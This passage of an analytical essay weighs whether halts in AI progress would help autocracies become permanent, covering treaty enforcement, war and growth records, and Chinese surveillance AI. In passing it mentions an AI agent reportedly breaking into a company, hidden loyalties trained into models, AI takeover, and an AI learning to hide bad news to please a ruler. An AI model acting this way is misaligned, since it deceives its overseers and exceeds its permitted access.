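Automated forces loyal to a ruler are much less advanced than AI surveillance. Armies have plenty of drones, but people still build, repair and command them. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups ties the replacement of soldiers and officials to AI "more broadly capable than humans". Such AI could probably also speed up research and production, so it would be close to the level that transforms the world. This is a serious problem for Reistad's claim because, even if surveillance needs only weak AI, a ruler still depends on guards who might refuse to shoot.

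A halt on new models would not necessarily stop a regime from building more robots. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop AI from becoming more generally capable but would allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. A police robot could use much of the same navigation software. Over 50 years, a dictator might fill the barracks with obedient but fairly stupid robots, although he would still need people to maintain them.

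Succession is harder still. A dictator could leave an AI to enforce his wishes after his death, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can give a model a particular goal by adjusting its weights, and that users can still trick models into breaking their developers' rules. He would be unwise to leave the state to a system that a clever rebel could manipulate. Ordinary inheritance sometimes works instead. North Korea's Kim family has passed down power twice since 1948, but that is far from showing that a dynasty can rule permanently.

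A long halt might even give an autocrat the reliable AI he lacks. For Scher and colleagues, the main purpose of a halt is to give researchers time to learn how to make AI reliably do what its makers intend. If the researchers succeeded, an autocrat could apply their methods to the models he already had.

Autocracies could last a very long time and still not absorb every country permanently. Suppose each open society has a 1% yearly chance of becoming an autocracy, and each autocracy has a 0.1% yearly chance of becoming open, so that it lasts a thousand years on average. In the long run, about 9% of countries would be open at any time. If 90 countries change independently, the chance that none of them is open on a given date is about 1 in 5,000. That chance would be higher if autocracies helped one another put down revolts, but their control has to be almost perfect before absorption becomes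 one-way.

The danger of a halt therefore depends heavily on its timing. A halt today would probably come too early for would-be permanent rulers, because they could use AI to watch their subjects but not yet to replace their soldiers or secure their succession. A late halt is more dangerous because AI might by then be good enough to staff a dictatorship. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers a "last-minute wake-up", in which leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and has done substantial harm. But at the present pace, AI might take only a year or two to go from making permanent control possible to transforming the world, and governments would have to halt it within that time for the danger to arise.

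### How long a halt could last

The deliberate delays of 2026 were very short. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had to pause its model training after an AI agent broke into the company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

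The delay will have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of only two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for capabilities research. The group expects that keeping this up throughout an intelligence explosion would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants legislation to require, would delay it by about three and a half to five months.

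*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill is not law, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

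If the ban worked, it might stop AI progress in roughly the range Reistad's argument requires. The sponsors' summary contains no limits on surveillance tools, so a government could keep using those it had. But the ban explicitly covers AI that could overthrow the United States government, which would deprive conspirators of their most useful tool.

A ban in one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland proposes that the United States pause as soon as possible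 to show China that it is serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as its lead allowed.

Proposed joint slowdowns would last much longer. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades. The table shows what share of open societies would fall during halts of different lengths, assuming AI is already good enough for permanent control.

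| Length of halt | Share fallen at 1% a year | Share fallen at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 10% | 18% |
| 50 years | 39% | 63% |
| 500 years | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each society's risk of absorption is 1% a year, even a 500-year halt in AI progress gives only about a 54% chance that all 90 fall. A 50-year halt would still do enormous damage, but dozens of open societies would remain at its end. For an even chance that all 90 fall within 50 years, the risk would have to be nearly 10% a year for each society, or about 3% for each bloc if the societies formed three blocs that each fell as a unit.

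Few arms agreements last even that long. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modelled on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The main treaty on those missiles took effect in 1988 and ended when the United States withdrew in 2019. Bans can also last longer than planned. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 led it to give up nuclear power completely. But Germany didn't have to fear that neighbours who kept their reactors would dominate it, as a country that pauses AI might fear of its rivals.

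States would have strong reasons to cheat on an AI treaty. The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubts that the major powers would trust one another enough to stop, or to let rivals inspect their advanced hardware and software. An autocracy might welcome a treaty that kept a democratic rival from gaining a decisive lead. It could also keep its own project secret more easily than a democracy could, with no free press to expose it.

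A technical stall would need no treaty, and no autocracy could evade it by cheating. But chips and algorithms would both have to stop improving for generations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three every year, and progress in 2026 gives little reason to expect a stall soon. A war that destroyed the most advanced chip factories could cause a stall, though probably only until somebody rebuilt them.

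### Whether enforcing a pause would spread autocracy

The amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability is falling, which is also why a long pause might need intrusive enforcement. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². If the amount needed kept falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would drop below the lower limit in just over four years and take almost 60,000 times less computing after ten. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

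To avoid this, they would restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Enforcing this would require deciding which ideas were illegal and finding the people working on them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists monitoring AI researchers' computers among the possible measures. Control of chips is also a source of power, because businesses, hospitals and newspapers may all come to depend on them, and officials could deny computing to the opposition as well as to dangerous projects.

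Scher and colleagues reply that enforcement could stay narrow. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. The treaty they propose would let people keep up to 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, so ordinary users would notice little. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so interviews and whistleblower protections are a plausible alternative to mass surveillance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking the chips, because secret data centres would be hard to find.

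They accept that autocrats could misuse the system but consider the alternative worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company would build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a strong argument for accepting some monitoring, though it depends on superintelligence being both close and controllable.

Narrow monitoring looks sufficient for a pause of about ten years and would barely affect *h*. It looks much less secure for a pause of a century, because a single leaked discovery could make training cheap enough to hide. Governments would then have to watch far more people or let the pause fail. A longer pause therefore gives absorption more time and is also more likely to speed it up. If the extra surveillance doubled *h* from 1% to 2% a year, 63% of open societies would lose their freedom during a 50-year halt, instead of 39%.

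The choice of enforcer also matters. The proposed treaty would start with an executive council of the United States and China, which would give an autocracy a large say over the world's computing. The council might only preserve a balance between its members. But if it became strong enough to search and punish any country, it would be close to a world government, and absorption would have been interrupted.

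### What open societies could do with the time

A slower period could also make open societies much harder to capture. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the delay in *AI 2040* comes with more transparency from AI companies and with power spread more widely across companies and countries. Amodei wants every frontier company to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He proposes this mainly for safety, but the evaluators might also notice an executive training a hidden loyalty into a model.

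Laws would have to cover governments as well as companies. The European Union's AI Act prohibits social scoring and real-time biometric identification, but *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* warns that the Act may not cover AI advice that makes such systems cheaper to build. Courts and parliaments could close gaps like this during a slowdown if the people in power wanted them to.

If *h*, the rate at which open societies fall, starts at 1% a year and better safeguards halve it every 20 years, only about 25% of open societies would ever fall, however long the halt lasted. If safeguards don't improve, *h* stays at 1% and the same share would fall in 29 years. The time to prepare may be short, because the tools for a deliberate slowdown do not exist yet. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international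 effort to develop them.

Autocracies would meanwhile face the ordinary causes of collapse. Their opponents would have decades to learn the weaknesses of surveillance systems whose AI was no longer improving, and 80,000 Hours notes that new technology can help resistance movements share information. Regimes would learn too, so their surveillance might still become more effective. But if AI progress halted before machines could replace soldiers, human generals could fight over the succession when a dictator died.

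## Whether interruptions favour autocracies or open societies

An event that ends gradual absorption will probably leave some governments much stronger than others, so it matters whether autocracies or open societies usually do better in such upheavals. Political scientists and economists have compared how the two kinds of regime fight, grow, invent and gather information. Almost all their evidence comes from periods when rulers needed human soldiers, workers and officials, and some of it may not apply once AI can do those jobs.

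### Success in war

In *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam (2002) found that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815 and had almost never lost a war they started. Their earlier statistical study, *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (1998), covered all wars between states from 1816 to 1982 and controlled for differences in strength, terrain and strategy. Democracies that started wars were significantly more likely to win. Democracies that were attacked also did better than other countries, but by a smaller margin.

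In their book, the two political scientists say they think democracies win wars because elected leaders choose them carefully, knowing that a defeat could remove them from office, and because soldiers from democratic societies show more initiative in battle. They reject the explanations that democracies are richer or come to one another's aid. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, adds that elected leaders get better information, because newspapers can criticise a bad plan and generals can warn, without fearing punishment, that a war would go badly. An autocrat hears fewer warnings, and if he loses he can often use repression to stay in power.

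But choosing wars carefully does not necessarily make a country more powerful. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each have ten opportunities to start a war, five with a 90% chance of victory and five with a 50% chance. If the democracy takes only the five better opportunities, it wins 90% of its wars, or 4.5 on average. If the autocracy takes all ten, it wins only 70% of its wars but averages seven victories. A reckless state could therefore gain more than a cautious one, provided it could survive its defeats.

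The record is also in dispute. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, found that the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included draws. One of the omitted draws was the Vietnam War. President Johnson's officials knew that escalation would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme. Reiter replies that Vietnam may be the exception that proves the rule. Other critics want to count some democratic victories as draws because they brought no lasting benefit. Reiter answers that the same standard would turn many autocratic victories into defeats, including Germany's conquests of Norway and France in the Second World War. That is a fair reply to those critics, but it does not address Downes's statistical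 objection.

AI would remove much of any advantage democracies have in war. Soldiers' initiative won't matter if both sides fight with machines. Elected leaders may also become less cautious, because public support for a war falls as casualties rise, and a robot army could fight for years with few human casualties. An autocrat could get franker military advice from an AI than from his generals, if he wanted it.

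Caution would help open societies least in a race for a decisive technological lead. They can't choose when a rival's AI project succeeds, and both sides would probably work largely in secret. Reiter and Stam argue that democracies behave more like other states when they act covertly, and even start ventures that are doomed to fail. A long contest may also hurt open societies, since *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) reports that democracies appear less likely to win long wars.

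### Economic growth

Economic growth could matter more than war if one bloc gains a decisive lead by outproducing its rivals. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. It found that becoming a democracy raised a country's output per person by about 20% over the following 25 years, compared with remaining an autocracy.

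Measuring this effect is difficult because countries often become democracies during a recession, so a simple comparison could make the recession or the recovery look like an effect of democracy. To deal with this, Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for each country's output in earlier years, compared countries with similar recent economic histories, and used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict when a country would change regime. All three methods gave gains of roughly 20–25%, which makes the result fairly convincing.

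The gain comes slowly, however. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, and only a little richer after ten to fifteen. Spread over 25 years, a 20% gain is about 0.7% a year. If one of two equal-sized economies gained 20% on the other, its share of their combined output would rise from 50% to about 55%. That could be decisive in Tom Davidson's model of accelerating growth, where the larger economy keeps pulling ahead. But the gain is one-off, and long-established democracies presumably already have it.

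The reasons for the gain may not hold after automation either. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracies taxed more, carried out more economic reforms, sent more children to school and reduced child mortality. Healthy, educated workers will add less to output if machines do most of the work. An advantage in productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital, would be more likely to last, but the study found no evidence of one. Its estimates of democracy's effect on productivity after 25 years ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 7%, all with wide margins of error.

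Democracies might still invest more or make better economic policy after automation. For example, they would have an advantage if an autocrat gave the robot factories to his relatives. But the growth record gives little reason to expect open societies to win a race that lasts only a few years.

### Surveillance and innovation in China

Economists have traditionally expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, because inventors fear the state will seize what they create and rulers fear new technology will weaken them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found an exception in Chinese facial recognition, which the government wanted in order to control its citizens, and its purchases helped companies develop more of the technology.

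Researchers compared records of 9,267 episodes of unrest with nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the next three months. To test whether it worked, the researchers looked at weather that made protests more likely. Such weather increased unrest less where the police already had more AI. An increase in AI of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, cut the weather's effect by a quarter, and the same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. AI bought by other government departments had no such effect, so the places with more police AI were probably not calmer just because they were better governed.

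The companies benefited too. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

This is good evidence that repression and innovation can support each other, but not that autocracies innovate faster than open societies. The study compared companies and places within China, with no democratic country as a control. Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new products as small inventions rather than breakthroughs, and do not think repression is the main source of China's AI innovation. They also note that American military research helped create the internet, so a democracy's demand for security can have similar effects.

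AI that did the research itself could remove some of autocracy's traditional disadvantages. A dictator would no longer have to worry about his best scientists emigrating, or have to promise not to confiscate their companies. But he would still need chips, energy and a good enough AI to start with, and the United States currently leads China in models and investment.

*AI-tocracy* also contains early evidence that AI can reduce a regime's dependence on people. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial-recognition systems, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. But the police still need some officers on the street to make arrests.

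### What frightened people tell a dictator

The most common reason to expect autocracies to use AI badly is that people who fear punishment hide what they think. The data used to train a regime's AI therefore become less informative as repression increases, and the AI should perform worse. Political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper described in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

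To test this, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used (Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023)). AI was less accurate at censorship when there had already been more censorship and repression. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that more data, more computing power or better algorithms would not be enough to solve the problem.

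Censorship can still suppress a known topic. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Chinese officials dealt with a clip of Xi Jinping referring to immortality. When one user sent a colleague a joke about it on the messaging app WeChat, the message disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. Users then decided not to write other jokes, which the censors could not see.

Bad information could also lead a dictator into serious mistakes. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI makes dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized*, they warn that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing the regime's own fantasies. An AI system that had learned from people who were afraid to disagree might tell a ruler that the public would support a war. *The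 Limits of Authoritarian AI* adds that automation doesn't remove uncertainty. Officials still have to decide how suspicious a citizen must look before the police act, and the system will make mistakes whatever threshold they choose.

This evidence is compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduced unrest in China, because the two kinds of AI rely on different information. Facial recognition can identify protesters who hide their opinions, but a system that predicts public opinion has to learn from honest statements. Fear therefore damages a regime's understanding of its people more than its ability to find and punish them. That ability may be enough to keep a dictator in power, even if his poorer understanding makes him more likely to misjudge a rival.

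Replacing officials with AI would solve part of the problem, since officials hide bad news for fear of punishment. The regime could also learn from people's purchases and movements, which are harder to fake than opinions, or train its AI on what people say in freer countries. But if the dictator rewarded the AI for answers that pleased him, it would learn to hide bad news too. Better information looks the most likely of open societies' past advantages to survive automation, but only if their leaders use it.

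### Bremmer's claim that AI favours closed systems

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues in *Ian Bremmer expects the next wave of technological innovation to favour closed, consolidated political systems* (2025) that AI could make autocracies more stable than democracies. About twenty years ago, he drew a "J-curve" relating a country's stability to its openness. In his curve, tightly closed countries such as dictatorships were fairly stable, mature democracies were more stable, and countries in between were the most likely to collapse.

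Bremmer thinks technology changes the shape of the J curve. The early internet favoured openness by helping citizens organise, but large databases and surveillance later gave more power to governments and technology companies. He expects AI to flatten the J into a shallow U at first, making both very closed and very open societies more fragile. Later, as a few organisations come to control the best models, the curve could flip so that closed systems become the most stable. He expects China to become more repressive and the United States to become more centralised, with a few technology owners gaining influence over public life.

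He allows for one way out, in which decentralised, open-source AI ends up ahead of the closed models. His example is a group of engineers and activists in Taiwan who are building a public model from DeepSeek, a Chinese product. He also notes that societies eventually adapted to the printing press, railways and broadcasting.

Almost any near-term evidence would fit this argument, which weakens it. If autocracies and democracies both became less stable, that would match the U, and if autocracies became more stable, that would match the later flip. Bremmer gives no dates that would help distinguish the two stages. Yang's evidence also suggests that a closed system may have worse data than its size implies, so China's "vast data troves" could be less valuable than Bremmer assumes.

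Bris (2026), in *From the J Curve to the L Curve*, accepts much of Bremmer's diagnosis but thinks democracies can still compete. He argues that stability and power now depend on controlling advanced technology, in open and closed countries alike. He notes that Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, neither a liberal democracy, are among the five most competitive economies in a 2026 ranking. He advises democracies to pool their resources, set the rules for new technology and offer AI that people can trust. Trust could help to sell AI to hospitals and banks, but it would be much less useful against a rival with a decisive military lead.

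Even if Bremmer is right, a stable regime will not necessarily gain when power shifts suddenly. A dictatorship could be impossible to overthrow from within and still fall far behind in technology. His claim mainly supports a higher absorption rate and fewer exits from autocracy. It affects the outcome of an interrupting event only if closed regimes also have the chips, factories or weapons to exploit the event.

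### Adding up the outcomes

None of this evidence shows that either kind of regime has a reliable advantage in every event, so each event needs its own estimate. We can then calculate the overall chance of permanent human autocracy by multiplying the chance that each event comes first by the chance that it ends in such an autocracy, and adding the results. All the numbers in the table below are invented to illustrate this calculation.

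| What comes first | Chance of coming first (invented) | Chance it ends in permanent human autocracy (invented) | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual absorption finishes | 5% | 100% | 5 points |
| Decisive lead | 45% | 40% | 18 points |
| Agreed world government | 15% | 25% | 3.75 points |
| Rapid settlement of space | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| AI takeover | 25% | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | about 32% |

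Each outcome again counts only toward the event that came first. Decisive leads account for over half of the 32 points, and gradual absorption for only 5.

The next table shows how the total changes under different assumptions.

| Change to the invented numbers | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Absorption can't happen, and the other chances of coming first are scaled up to 100% | 28% |
| A decisive lead ends in autocracy 10% of the time instead of 40% | 18% |
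| A decisive lead always ends in autocracy | 59% |
| An AI takeover comes first 50% of the time, and the other chances are scaled down | 21% |

Removing absorption lowers the total by only about four points, because other events take its place and some of them also end in autocracy. Making a decisive lead safer lowers it by more than 13 points. On these numbers, someone who wanted to prevent permanent autocracy would do better to work on who controls a decisive lead than on keeping the last open societies from falling. If absorption had a 60% chance of coming first, stopping it would matter far more.

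A lower chance of human autocracy does not always mean a better future. For example, doubling the chance of an AI takeover reduces the chance of human autocracy from 32% to 21%, but only because it makes humans less likely to be in charge at all.

Invented numbers can show which assumptions matter most, but not whether the real chance is closer to 3% or 60%, or whether the table is missing a row. The table's chances for which event comes first add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future in which open societies become permanently safe from takeover and no interrupting event ever comes. The table also treats each outcome as either autocratic or not, which fits space settlement badly. The 50% for space settlement could mean an even chance that autocracies get most of the stars. If any sizeable autocratic share counted, that figure might be 90%, and the total would rise by four points.

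Changing one number while holding the others fixed is also unrealistic. If loyal AI helped dictators stay in power, for example, it would probably raise both the chance that absorption finishes first and the chance that a decisive lead ends in autocracy.

### Regional autocracy as a starting position

Leaving out absorption also understates how much regional autocracy matters. An autocracy that never spread beyond its own borders could still win a decisive lead, help found a world government or claim part of space. If more of the powerful countries are autocratic when an event comes, an autocrat is more likely to be in a position to exploit it.

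Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a decisive lead ends in permanent autocracy 80% of the time if an autocracy gains it and 30% of the time if an open society does. The 30% includes the risk of a coup in the leading democracy. If there is a 20% chance that the leader is an autocracy, the overall chance is the 40% in the table (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%). If regional autocracy spreads until that 20% becomes 50%, the overall chance rises to 55%, and the total for all events rises from about 32% to about 38.5%. Partial absorption then adds nearly seven percentage points, more than complete absorption contributes in the original table.

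This effect depends on whether the leader's starting regime matters. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that it would matter very little, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence could defeat the president, Congress and the army of even a democratic country. If so, both the 80% and the 30% should be close to 100%. One commenter replies that many rivals are racing at once, and that people inside an institution often resist an illegitimate seizure of power by leaking secrets, sabotaging the plan or changing sides. The commenter adds that overwhelming military superiority did not let the United States establish stable governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq.

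Whether an interruption favours autocracies or open societies probably depends on how many people it still takes to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but warns that AI could let a small group seize power without other people's help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, any of whom could have refused to continue. If a future project needs only a few dozen people, a democracy's laws and habits will offer less protection. They could still matter before that point, because courts, legislators and journalists could demand safeguards that a dictator would never allow.

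Which countries fall matters more than how many. Losing twenty small democracies might hardly change the race for a decisive lead, but losing the United States, or the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines, could change it completely. If each open society has a 1% yearly chance of falling and AGI has a 10% yearly chance of arriving, the rates used earlier, only about 9% of open societies would fall before AGI. But if five of them were essential to the leading AI bloc, the chance of at least one of those five falling before AGI would be one in three.

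Even an autocracy that would have collapsed after twenty years could gain a decisive lead in its fifth year and use that lead to stay in power permanently.
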